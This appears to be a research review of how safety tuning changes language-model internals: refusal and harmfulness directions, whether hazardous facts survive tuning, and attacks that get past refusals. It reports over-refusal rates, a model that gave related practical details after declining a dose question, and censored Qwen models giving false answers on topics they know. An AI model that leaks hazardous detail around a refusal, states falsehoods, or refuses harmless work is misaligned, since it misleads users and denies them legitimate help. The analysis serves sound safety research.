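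They also built an artificial world in which they knew every fact a model had seen. It contained invented relations between drugs and their effects. They classed a statement that drug B leads to heart failure as harmless, because a patient might need to know about side effects, but classed telling someone which drug would cause heart failure as harmful.

Filtering the harmful statements out of the training text did not prevent harmful answers. The model could still infer them from the harmless statements, and did so in 30.6 per cent of one set of adversarial tests. Removing every statement about a dangerous effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. When the researchers restored the harmless statements and added safety judgments, the rate of harmful answers was 7.6 per cent and accuracy on safe questions was 75 per cent.

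The model with safety judgments was trained on the same statements about drugs as the model with the 30.6 per cent rate. It was safer because it had learned to stop before giving a harmful answer, not because the facts behind that answer had been removed.

### Stronger suppression and stored facts

Kumar and colleagues measured suppression across whole responses, including words such as "the" and "of". If a model gave "the" a probability of 0.5 at some point in an unsafe response, suppression of 9.0 would reduce it to about 0.00006. The model can still use the word, but it has become very unlikely to continue that response. A similar fall in the probability of a name or quantity is therefore not evidence that the model has lost the fact.

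Kumar and colleagues trained only small corrections to the attention parts of each layer and left the feed-forward parts unchanged. If Geva and colleagues are right that feed-forward layers act as memories, the curriculum produced its much stronger suppression without altering those memories. The changes to attention could still stop the model from using them in some contexts.

A better test would compare correct and incorrect answers to the same dangerous question. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a log probability of −2 and a wrong one −5. If safety tuning lowers both by 9, they become −11 and −14. The model is now very unlikely to write either, but it still ranks the correct answer higher, so K, the measure of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues used, would not change. If safety tuning had destroyed the fact, the model should no longer favor the correct answer, and over many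 such questions K should fall towards one half.

Neither an average over unsafe responses nor KL divergence can distinguish between these outcomes, because neither separates correct details from incorrect ones. MMLU scores can't distinguish between them either, since a model could keep its general academic knowledge and lose a few dangerous facts. DPO might even weaken correct details more than incorrect ones if the unsafe responses in its training data were mostly accurate.

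If someone can only ask the model questions, strongly suppressing a fact throughout a response may be almost as effective as removing it. The difference matters more when someone can examine the model's hidden states or train it further.

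## What safety tuning changes inside the model

Output probabilities are not enough to determine whether safety tuning alters stored facts, so researchers have compared the internals of models before and after post-training. They mostly find that facts about ordinary subjects survive and that the model gains new mechanisms that affect how it responds. But nearly all of this work concerns harmless facts or offensive language, and much of it covers post-training as a whole, which includes more than safety tuning.

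### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a method for finding the hidden states that affect an answer. Du and colleagues used a version with pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Each prompt contained four example statements marked TRUE or FALSE, then the statement to be judged and the words "This statement is:". The method has three steps:

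1. Run the model on the true statement about Paris and save the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. Run it on the false statement about Seattle. A model that knows the fact should answer FALSE.
3. Run the Seattle statement again, but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the same layer and position in the Paris run. Let the model finish, and see whether its answer moves towards TRUE.

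The researchers repeated the third step for each layer and token, and scored every replacement with the formula:

M = log( P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) )

Suppose the model gives the Seattle statement a 0.02 probability of TRUE and 0.98 of FALSE, which is a score of about −3.9. If replacing a hidden state in the city's name raises TRUE to 0.90 and lowers FALSE to 0.10, the score rises to 2.2, so that hidden state has a large effect on the answer. The hidden state for "is" has no effect if replacing it leaves the score at −3.9.

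Averaging the scores over many pairs gives a map with one cell for each layer and token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the high scores were at the city, the country and the last token of the prompt. This fits a simple account in which the model combines the city with the country and passes the result to the last token, where it produces its answer.

### Maps of the same facts before and after post-training

Du and colleagues made these maps for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the finished assistant, and a version with only supervised fine-tuning. Across seven sets of statements, the base model's map correlated with the assistant's at 0.98 or higher and with the fine-tuned version's at 0.979 or higher. The researchers concluded that post-training has little influence on where a model stores its facts.

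Results for Mistral 7B were similar, except that the correlation was −0.08 for a fine-tuned version judging negated statements about Spanish words. That model gave false statements an average 78 per cent probability of being true, so there was no correct judgment for the method to trace.

The correlations probably make the maps look more alike than they are. Before calculating them, the researchers rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and set every cell in the lower half of that range to zero, which removes many small disagreements. Even so, single cells differed by as much as 0.5. The maps are also averages, so if post-training had damaged a handful of the 238 pairs about cities, the maps would hardly have changed. Two of the seven sets consisted of number comparisons, such as "Seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three", which a model may be able to work out without having stored the answer.

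The maps also don't show where facts are stored, because causal tracing finds the hidden states that influence an answer, while the facts are in the weights that act on those states. In the earliest layers, for example, the hidden states for "Seattle" mostly record which word is there. Replacing them with those for "Paris" does much the same as changing the word in the prompt, which makes the statement true. The answer changes as a result, but this doesn't mean that those layers hold the fact that Paris is in France.

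*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing helps researchers choose where to edit a fact. The tracing results explained at most 3.2 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

Du and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence that facts survive post-training. They took hidden states from the base model's run on a true statement and put them into the assistant's run on the matching false one. This almost always moved the assistant's answer towards TRUE, so the assistant can still use the base model's representation of a fact. Putting the assistant's hidden states into the base model often failed to have the same effect. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones. The new representations may encode the same facts in a form that the base model's later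 layers can't use.

They also tested statements drawn from the fine-tuning data, in case facts that appear in post-training give different results. The correlations were again above 0.99, but the statements covered facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which the base model had almost certainly learned already.

Two studies from September 2026 reached similar conclusions by examining attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked at why assistants agree with a wrong answer that someone has stated. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged, but the heads that most strongly carry the stated opinion had more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

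*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studied prompts that contradict a fact stored in a model's weights. Instruction tuning kept the same attention heads, connected in largely the same way, but made the models give less weight to a short, unsupported contradiction. A fluent false passage could still lead them to the false answer. In both studies, post-training changed how strongly the model relied on different sources for its answer, but neither study isolated the effect of safety tuning.

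### The truth direction and the refusal direction

Du and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training on two directions in hidden-state space, one that separates true from false statements and one that separates refused from answered requests. The truth direction was very similar in both models. They built probes from this direction using five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. On the Llama assistant's hidden states, probes built from the base model were 81 to 99 per cent accurate, compared with 82 to 99 per cent for probes built from the assistant itself.

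To test whether the model uses the truth direction, the researchers changed the hidden states. Adding the base model's truth direction to the assistant's hidden states made the assistant label "The city of Paris is in China" as true, with a probability of 0.94. Adding the assistant's own direction had the same effect. Post-training therefore preserved a direction that affects which statements the model labels as true. But the direction doesn't contain individual facts, so a model could lose the fact that Paris is in France, keep the direction, and represent the false statement as true.

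The refusal direction changed much more. The base model's version had little in common with the assistant's, and it had much less effect on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers added each direction to the hidden states for 100 harmless requests and counted the refusals:

| Assistant model | No change | Assistant's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 100% | 8% |
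| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The one clear exception was the version of Llama with supervised fine-tuning alone, which refused 85 per cent of harmless requests when the researchers added the base model's direction.

These results suggest that post-training gives a model a largely new way of triggering refusals, although the Llama base model already refused 21 per cent of harmful requests. Because the base model refused so rarely, the difference between its hidden states for harmful and harmless requests may reflect the subject of a request more than a decision to refuse. Later work treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions.

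The choice of token may have exaggerated the change in Llama. The researchers used the token position that worked best for each model, which for Llama was the fourth from the end in the base model and the last in the assistant. Hidden states at different tokens can differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. But token choice can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers used the last token for both versions of Gemma and Qwen, and the base model's direction still worked poorly.

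### Bypassing toxic components

If stored material survives post-training, something must stop the model from using it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes how this works for toxic language. The researchers trained a probe to detect toxic comments from the hidden states of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million parameters. They then searched the feed-forward layers, which Geva and colleagues had compared to key-value memories, for the 128 values closest to the probe's direction. Several of these values made insults or swear words more likely.

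Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO to prefer inoffensive text. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies fell from 0.453 to 0.208. For example, its most likely next word after "Holy" changed from a swear word to "cow".

The weights had barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the old and new versions throughout the network, including for the toxic values. But the model activated those values to a different degree. Suppose a memory has the key (1, 0) and the value v. When the hidden state is (2, 1), the memory adds 2v. If earlier layers shift the hidden state to (0, 1), it adds nothing, even though its key and value are unchanged. Lee and colleagues found a shift of this kind, produced by tiny changes to many weights in earlier layers. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic components rather than removing them.

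Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this explanation was incomplete. In each of four models, GPT-2 medium and three newer ones, they set the 256 most toxic-looking neurons (each a key-value pair) to their post-DPO activations and left the others unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced toxicity only from 0.496 to 0.488, whereas DPO itself reduced it to 0.241. Across the four models, these neurons accounted for 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect.

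Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the hidden state away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the new activations of all the neurons that reduced toxicity, they came close to DPO's result or beat it in every model.

The two studies differ on which neurons matter, but both found that the values hardly changed. Lee and colleagues chose components that resembled a probe's direction, but most of DPO's effect turned out to lie elsewhere, so choosing components this way can miss most of what tuning does.

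These results concern toxic language rather than facts, and the models learned to write politely, which is different from learning to refuse. They still suggest one way that safety tuning could suppress a fact without deleting it. If the hidden state no longer matches the keys that retrieve the fact, the model may fail to recall the fact even though it still encodes it. Neither study tested this. A high cosine similarity also does not prove that every fact is intact, because two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 differ by about 14 per cent of that length.

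### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined how safety tuning changes a model's weights. To control what counted as unsafe, they trained a small model on an invented language. Each request combined an operation with something to perform it on, and safety depended on the combination, just as "design a cycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. They then safety-tuned the model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a form of unlearning, each of which taught it to answer unsafe requests with a special token that stood for a refusal.

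Let W be the weights of a feed-forward layer before safety tuning and ΔW the change that tuning makes. For an input x, the tuned layer computes:

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

For safe requests, Jain and colleagues found that ΔWx was close to zero, so the layer worked almost as before. For unsafe requests, it was much larger and pointed mostly in directions the original weights rarely produced. Safety tuning had added a new signal to the layer's original output, Wx, which was still part of the sum.

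The new signal separated the hidden states of safe and unsafe requests into two clusters. The gap between them was widest in the deeper layers and grew with stronger tuning methods. The change was also scaled up and down by varying α in W + αΔW. Raising α above 1 made the supervised fine-tuned model's refusals more robust and preserved its performance on safe requests. This supports the idea that ΔW affects refusal behaviour and little else.

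However, the added signal changes the input that later layers receive for an unsafe request, so they may never retrieve a fact they would otherwise have used. The invented language also contained no facts about the world. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3 using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, but there they compared base models with finished assistants, so other parts of post-training could have contributed to the difference.

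### The search for a safety subspace

If safety tuning adds its own signal, it might also have its own subspace in the network, meaning a set of directions within a larger space. If that subspace were used only for safety, developers could protect refusals during later training without affecting anything else. It would also support the view that safety tuning leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

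Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for a distinct safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026). They compared the weight changes caused by post-training, by fine-tuning on mathematics and by fine-tuning on harmful replies, and measured how much the main directions of each change overlapped with those of the others. The overlap ranges from 0 for sets of directions at right angles to 1 for identical sets. For two single directions, it is the square of their cosine similarity, so two lines at 60 degrees have an overlap of 0.25.

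The changes from training on mathematics and from training on harmful replies overlapped the most. If safety had its own subspace, the greatest overlap should have been between the changes from post-training, which builds up safe behaviour, and those from training on harmful replies, which wears it down. Safety tuning alone, used in place of full post-training, produced changes that overlapped more with those from mathematics than with those from harmful replies. The same patterns appeared when one model was safety-tuned with DPO.

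In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a new weight change that lay along the main directions of post-training. Keeping these directions made training on both mathematics and harmful replies more effective than keeping random directions did. They took this to mean that the directions are important for learning in general and not specific to safety.

The effect was not equally strong for harmfulness and mathematics. When the researchers kept half of the directions in Llama 2 7B, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.61 with the main directions and at most 2.15 with random ones. Accuracy in mathematics was 26 per cent with the main directions and 25 per cent with random ones. The two scales are hard to compare, but the results do not rule out some specialisation.

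The study found no separate subspace in the hidden states either. Harmful prompts from two different collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems. This can be true even though the probes of Zhang and colleagues distinguished harmful from harmless text almost perfectly. The overlap measure depends on the directions in which the hidden states are most spread out, while a probe needs only one direction in which the two groups differ, and that can be a direction in which neither group spreads out much.

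Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a particular model can have directions that strongly affect refusal, but they deny that this proves there is a stable subspace that represents only safety. They tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still have a separate nonlinear representation.

The result from Ponkshe and colleagues is also compatible with that of Jain and colleagues, because the former compared the change from safety tuning with changes from other training, while the latter compared it with a layer's original weights. Safety tuning may add something new to a layer while using the same directions as other new learning. Shared directions don't show that safety tuning damages facts, but they mean nobody can assume that refusals are stored separately and that facts are therefore safe.

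### Hazardous concepts behind equally safe answers

Most of these studies looked at harmless facts, toxic language or general patterns in the network. *DangerLens* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for hazardous concepts in models that refuse. It compared two copies of each of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy was safety-tuned on 1,000 examples, and the other was trained on harmful replies before the same safety tuning. After tuning, both copies complied with fewer than 1 per cent of 320 harmful requests, so they would have seemed equally safe in a test of their answers.

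DangerLens then gave both copies 800 other prompts, covering eight kinds of harm. It took hidden states from four points in each reply, at layers from just before the middle of the network to near its end. It turned each hidden state into words with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how that state would affect the final layer and ranks the vocabulary accordingly. It kept the top 20 candidates. A separate language model, which wasn't told which copy the candidates came from, counted those that named a concrete harmful goal or a means of achieving it. This model did not count words about recognising or preventing harm.

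The copies with earlier harmful training had more of these words on average, but the difference was small. It was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine lists. It was about 0.07 in the other two models. The difference was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and type of harm. In the largest model, it was negative for cyber abuse and for hate and harassment.

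Its size also depended on how the team read the hidden states. They compared three methods, using one training run for each size of model:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lens for each copy | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Same lens for both copies | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Simpler lens with no fitted map | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

Eight of the nine differences are positive, so the finding is probably not an artifact of one lens. But the estimate for the 4-billion-parameter model varies almost sixfold, and none of these numbers reliably measures how much hazardous knowledge a model contains.

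The words, which included "phishing" and "credentials", give little evidence about that knowledge. A model has to represent the idea of phishing to recognise a request about it, but it can do so without knowing how to carry out an attack. Part of the difference may also come from the replies, since each copy wrote its own refusal and the team read the hidden states across that text. The team also did not test whether the model used these concepts when it chose to refuse. Du and colleagues ran that kind of test for the truth direction by changing the hidden states.

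DangerLens also compares two tuned models, not one model before and after tuning. It therefore shows that safety tuning did not erase every trace of the earlier harmful training. That training may itself have added concepts or made them more prominent. Finding out what safety tuning did to the concepts in the original models would require applying the same lens to those models.

### From geography to hazardous knowledge

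The best evidence that facts survive post-training comes from facts such as which country a city is in. Pretraining text repeats these facts very often, and no developer trains a model to withhold them, so they are among the facts that safety tuning is least likely to damage.

Hazardous details differ in both respects. Many are rare, and Calderon and colleagues found that models have more trouble recalling obscure facts, even ones they have encoded. A shift in the hidden states that has no effect on recalling "Paris is in France" could stop the model from recalling a detail it could barely retrieve before. DPO can also act on hazardous details directly if the harmful replies in its training data contain them.

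Researchers could test this by tracing true and false statements about a hazardous subject, along with harmless statements of similar rarity, in a model immediately before and after safety tuning. Du and colleagues compared a base model with a finished assistant, which mixes the effects of safety tuning with those of all the other training in between.

A safety-tuned model might refuse to judge the hazardous statements, so causal tracing would have no answer to measure. In that case, the researchers could apply a truth probe from the earlier version of the model to the hidden states of the safety-tuned one. Du and colleagues' probes still worked after post-training, but only on ordinary statements. If such a probe failed on hazardous statements, the researchers would still have to find out whether the model had lost the facts or now represented them differently.

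## What sets off a refusal

Safety tuning could teach a model to withhold certain facts whatever the question, or to refuse certain requests, in which case it may still give the same facts in answer to other questions. Developers have a reason to prefer the second, because a fact can be harmless in one answer and dangerous in another, as with the drug side effects in the artificial world of Li and colleagues.

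Most of the evidence suggests that refusals depend on the request. This evidence comes from the hidden states of models that refuse, tests of what models know about dangerous subjects, and models whose developers trained them to censor political facts.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the refusal direction in assistant versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Many researchers had assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness, because they usually compute it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

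They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat models place a few marker tokens between the request and the reply. At both points, the model has processed the entire request.

Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster of hidden states, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. Zhao and colleagues then took requests that the model had handled wrongly and checked which cluster they tended to be closer to:

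| Request | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

The hidden states at the end of the request reflected whether the request was harmful, and those a few tokens later reflected whether the model was about to refuse. A model can therefore refuse a request that its hidden states represent as harmless.

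Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two effects apart, the researchers added a question to each harmless request that asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while the model generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

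Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. But "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction may simply have made that word more likely. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the judgment of harm stayed the same.

The researchers also used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. On one set of harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, it was 75 per cent accurate, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. Qwen2's hidden states had often encoded the harmfulness of a prompt even though the model answered it.

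### Training the two signals to go together

If a model can represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it, an obvious remedy is to link the two signals. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, linked them in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after first finding that their separation depends on the layer. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, where a prompt could activate one without the other.

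They also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of the models' replies. The hidden states indicated harmful content while the model was writing it, even when they had not indicated that the request was harmful. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that hidden states still differ between harmful and harmless text far into a response.

HARC (short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) penalises a model when either signal is too weak on a harmful request:

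penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction, and m is the target for both on harmful requests. Suppose m is 0.5, and a harmful request has a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1. p_harm is above the target and adds nothing to the penalty, while p_ref falls 0.4 short and adds 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. On harmless requests, the penalty pushes both signals down to zero. The method applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, and another term keeps the model's predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones.

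After this training, attempts to get past the models' refusals succeeded less than a quarter as often as before. Chua and colleagues also report that the models refused fewer harmless requests and kept their general abilities. The method includes ordinary training on refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

HARC makes refusal depend on what the model is writing as well as what the user asked, which brings it closer to being triggered by specific facts. But the signal from the reply is an average over 32 tokens. It marks the text as harmful in general and would not single out a particular name or quantity.

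### Recognising a name

A knowledge refusal should depend on what the model knows. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of the mechanism in the 2 and 9 billion parameter Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature is active when the sum includes it.

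The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by how well it picked out unknown names:

score = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find features for known names. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One feature for known names was active on the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names was active on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

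These features came from the base model, but they also affected refusals in the assistant version. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smaller assistant refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the feature for known names made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

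Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training reused a distinction the base model had already learned. Safety refusals may rely less on what the base model learned, since Du and colleagues found that a base model's refusal direction had little effect on the assistant made from it.

The feature for unknown names also weakened the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. A knowledge refusal can therefore involve a change in recall as well as wording. The facts about the basketball player were still in the weights, but the model used them less. The experiment covered only knowledge refusals, so it doesn't show whether safety refusals also weaken recall.

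Recognising a name is also only a rough guide to whether a model knows a particular fact. A model may recognise a film and not know who wrote its music. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models' refusals match the gaps in their knowledge. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting the answer wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

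A single answer doesn't reveal these probabilities, so the researchers estimated the correlation from two runs. The model could decline questions in the first run, and in the second it had to answer the ones it had declined. If it declined 40 questions and then answered ten of them correctly, it had declined ten questions it could answer.

Across 16 models and five datasets, Pan and colleagues found that accurate models could still be unreliable at choosing which questions to refuse. Telling models to be more or less cautious changed how often they refused much more than it changed their scores on the index of this reliability. A knowledge refusal is therefore imperfect evidence that a model lacks a fact, even when the model has no reason to conceal it.

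### Training both kinds of refusal

Developers often teach the two kinds of refusal with different data and at different stages, so a difference inside the network may only reflect that training. To reduce this problem, Son and colleagues used one procedure to train versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on both kinds. The two refusal directions overlapped heavily in these versions, as they did in the original assistants.

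Models trained on safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second refused harmful requests reliably, but they lost substantial general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Models trained in the reverse order kept both. Son and colleagues suggest that safety-refusal training can suppress answers broadly when knowledge-refusal training follows it.

In this case, refusal training made models state fewer harmless facts correctly. But the scores are based on the models' answers, so they don't show whether the training removed the facts from the weights or only made the models less willing or able to state them.

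The researchers also found that a component specific to knowledge refusals stayed close to zero through most of the network and became strong only in the last layers. When they converted the direction shared by both kinds of refusal into words, it favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two kinds separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". These words describe grounds for declining rather than the subject of a particular question. Adding a component specific to one kind of refusal to the hidden states changed the reason a model gave for refusing.

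### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers also try to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with identical weights, reports tests of both errors. The prompts covered 16 sensitive subject areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran each test through its programming interface with no added instructions, and again with the instructions that the model receives on the claude.ai website:

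| Model | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, no instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

Every model refused more harmless requests on claude.ai and handled more of the harmful ones safely. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the instructions changed which requests it refused without changing any fact it had stored.

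These rates of over-refusal are far lower than the 22 to 48 per cent that Sun and colleagues found in their small reasoning models after safety training. However, the two sets of prompts were different, and models refuse more harmless prompts when those prompts look more like harmful ones. Handling unsafe requests better does not always mean refusing more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

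In some of its failures on harmful requests, Claude Fable 5.1 declined the explicit request and then gave practical details on a related point. In one case, it would not name a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, but they still show that refusing one question does not necessarily stop a model from sharing related knowledge.

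The table leaves out the separate filters that Anthropic adds to its public products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how these filters affected outside tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5. Prompts flagged by a filter never reached the model. Most evaluators used the programming interface, which returned a refusal, while in Anthropic's own apps an older model answered instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch to an older model. An evaluator who counted filtered prompts as wrong answers would have underestimated what the model knew.

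### Testing knowledge of dangerous subjects

Refusals also make it hard to tell whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, because a model that refuses every question scores zero however much it knows.

Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this problem. The evaluator supplies the answers and the model only has to pick a letter, so a question can test specialist knowledge without asking for instructions. The reply also reveals little beyond what is already in the question. Evaluators with access to a model's output probabilities can compare those of the letters even if the model would have written a refusal. Public question sets on hazardous subjects, such as WMDP, use this format.

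Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on multiple-choice virology questions, many of which include images. The model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Choosing an answer is easier than producing one, and a high score doesn't show that a model can carry out a project. Experts who worked with the model on open-ended tasks found mistakes of scale, and some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses.

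Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version of its models, which has no safeguards. Several of the published scores come from an earlier helpful-only version because, according to the system card, refusals tended to lower scores in the expert exercises and in the automated tests on known biological weapons. The automated tests included the multiple-choice virology test, so that format doesn't always prevent refusals.

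The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions. Some tendency to refuse may come from pretraining, since Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also refused some harmful requests.

Tests of this kind can also show that a model has little ability to do what it refuses to do, which the refusal alone would not reveal. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the finished model continued to refuse to run a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version did not refuse, but it fell well short of the ability needed to run one by itself.

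Comparing a helpful-only version with a finished model comes close to the before-and-after test needed to isolate how safety tuning affects knowledge. But Anthropic's helpful-only version was an earlier snapshot, so other training may also have contributed to any difference.

People who can use only the public product can have much less access than these scores suggest. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker obtained useful information for two of the 200 queries, both of which also had legitimate uses. The test covered Anthropic's safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the protection came from safety tuning.

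### Political censorship

Political censorship is easier to study than the withholding of dangerous facts, because the suppressed facts are often public. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines what such models know, using two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

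They had Qwen3 32B answer 960 questions on 12 subjects five times each. They took the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, limiting the number from each subject, and set ten aside for development, which left 90 for the test. One test question is which symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests.

To get reference answers, the researchers sampled 20 replies per question from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that answers such questions accurately. They split the replies into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had a different model check them. This produced more than 1,500 facts. Those for the question about symbols included candles and the image of "Tank Man", the man who stood in front of a column of tanks. They then sampled ten answers per question from each Qwen model, and another model recorded which facts each answer stated, omitted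 or contradicted.

The Qwen models often answered questions falsely but sometimes answered the same ones correctly, which is good evidence that they had learned many of the facts. These results do not measure the overall rate of censorship, because the researchers chose questions that the models had answered inaccurately and preferred those that got a mix of true and false replies over those that the models always refused.

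The models could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model could. Gekhman and colleagues found that models were also better at checking answers than at producing them when the facts were harmless. The classification result suggests that the models know the facts, but they might instead recognise false answers by their official tone.

Ordinary recall failure is a less likely explanation. Thinking before answering helps models recall harmless facts, but Casademunt and colleagues found it had no significant effect on honesty here. Several other changes to prompting or training made the Qwen models more truthful, though none removed all the falsehoods.

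Some false answers may have come from pretraining. If the pretraining text contained both the official account of an event and the facts that contradict it, a model could have learned both. Post-training might then have made the model more likely to give the official account, without teaching it anything new. Comparing the base model's answers with the assistant's would help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

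### Is censorship a kind of safety tuning?

What a model refuses depends partly on what its developers mean by safety. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats political censorship as a form of over-refusal, because the refused requests are not harmful in themselves. By contrast, a draft Chinese standard for labelling training data, translated by CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology*, counts censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety, alongside protecting people from physical harm.

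A related national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website on AI compliance, the standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse and at most 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. A developer could plausibly train political refusals and ordinary safety refusals together to meet these targets.

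Models differ in how similarly they represent politically sensitive subjects and harmful requests. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared an internal direction for each. The cosine similarity was about 0.05 in models from three developers, so the two directions had almost nothing in common, but it was 0.93 in a model from a fourth developer.

Frank also tested whether models represent political sensitivity. Probes perfectly separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 matched ones, but this was weak evidence because they did equally well on food and technology, and even on randomly assigned labels. In a better test, probes trained on five sensitive subjects were tried on a sixth. Their average accuracy was 94 to 100 per cent across eight models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. A model can therefore represent a subject as politically sensitive without a Chinese developer's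 censorship training, and the important difference between models is in how they respond to the subject.

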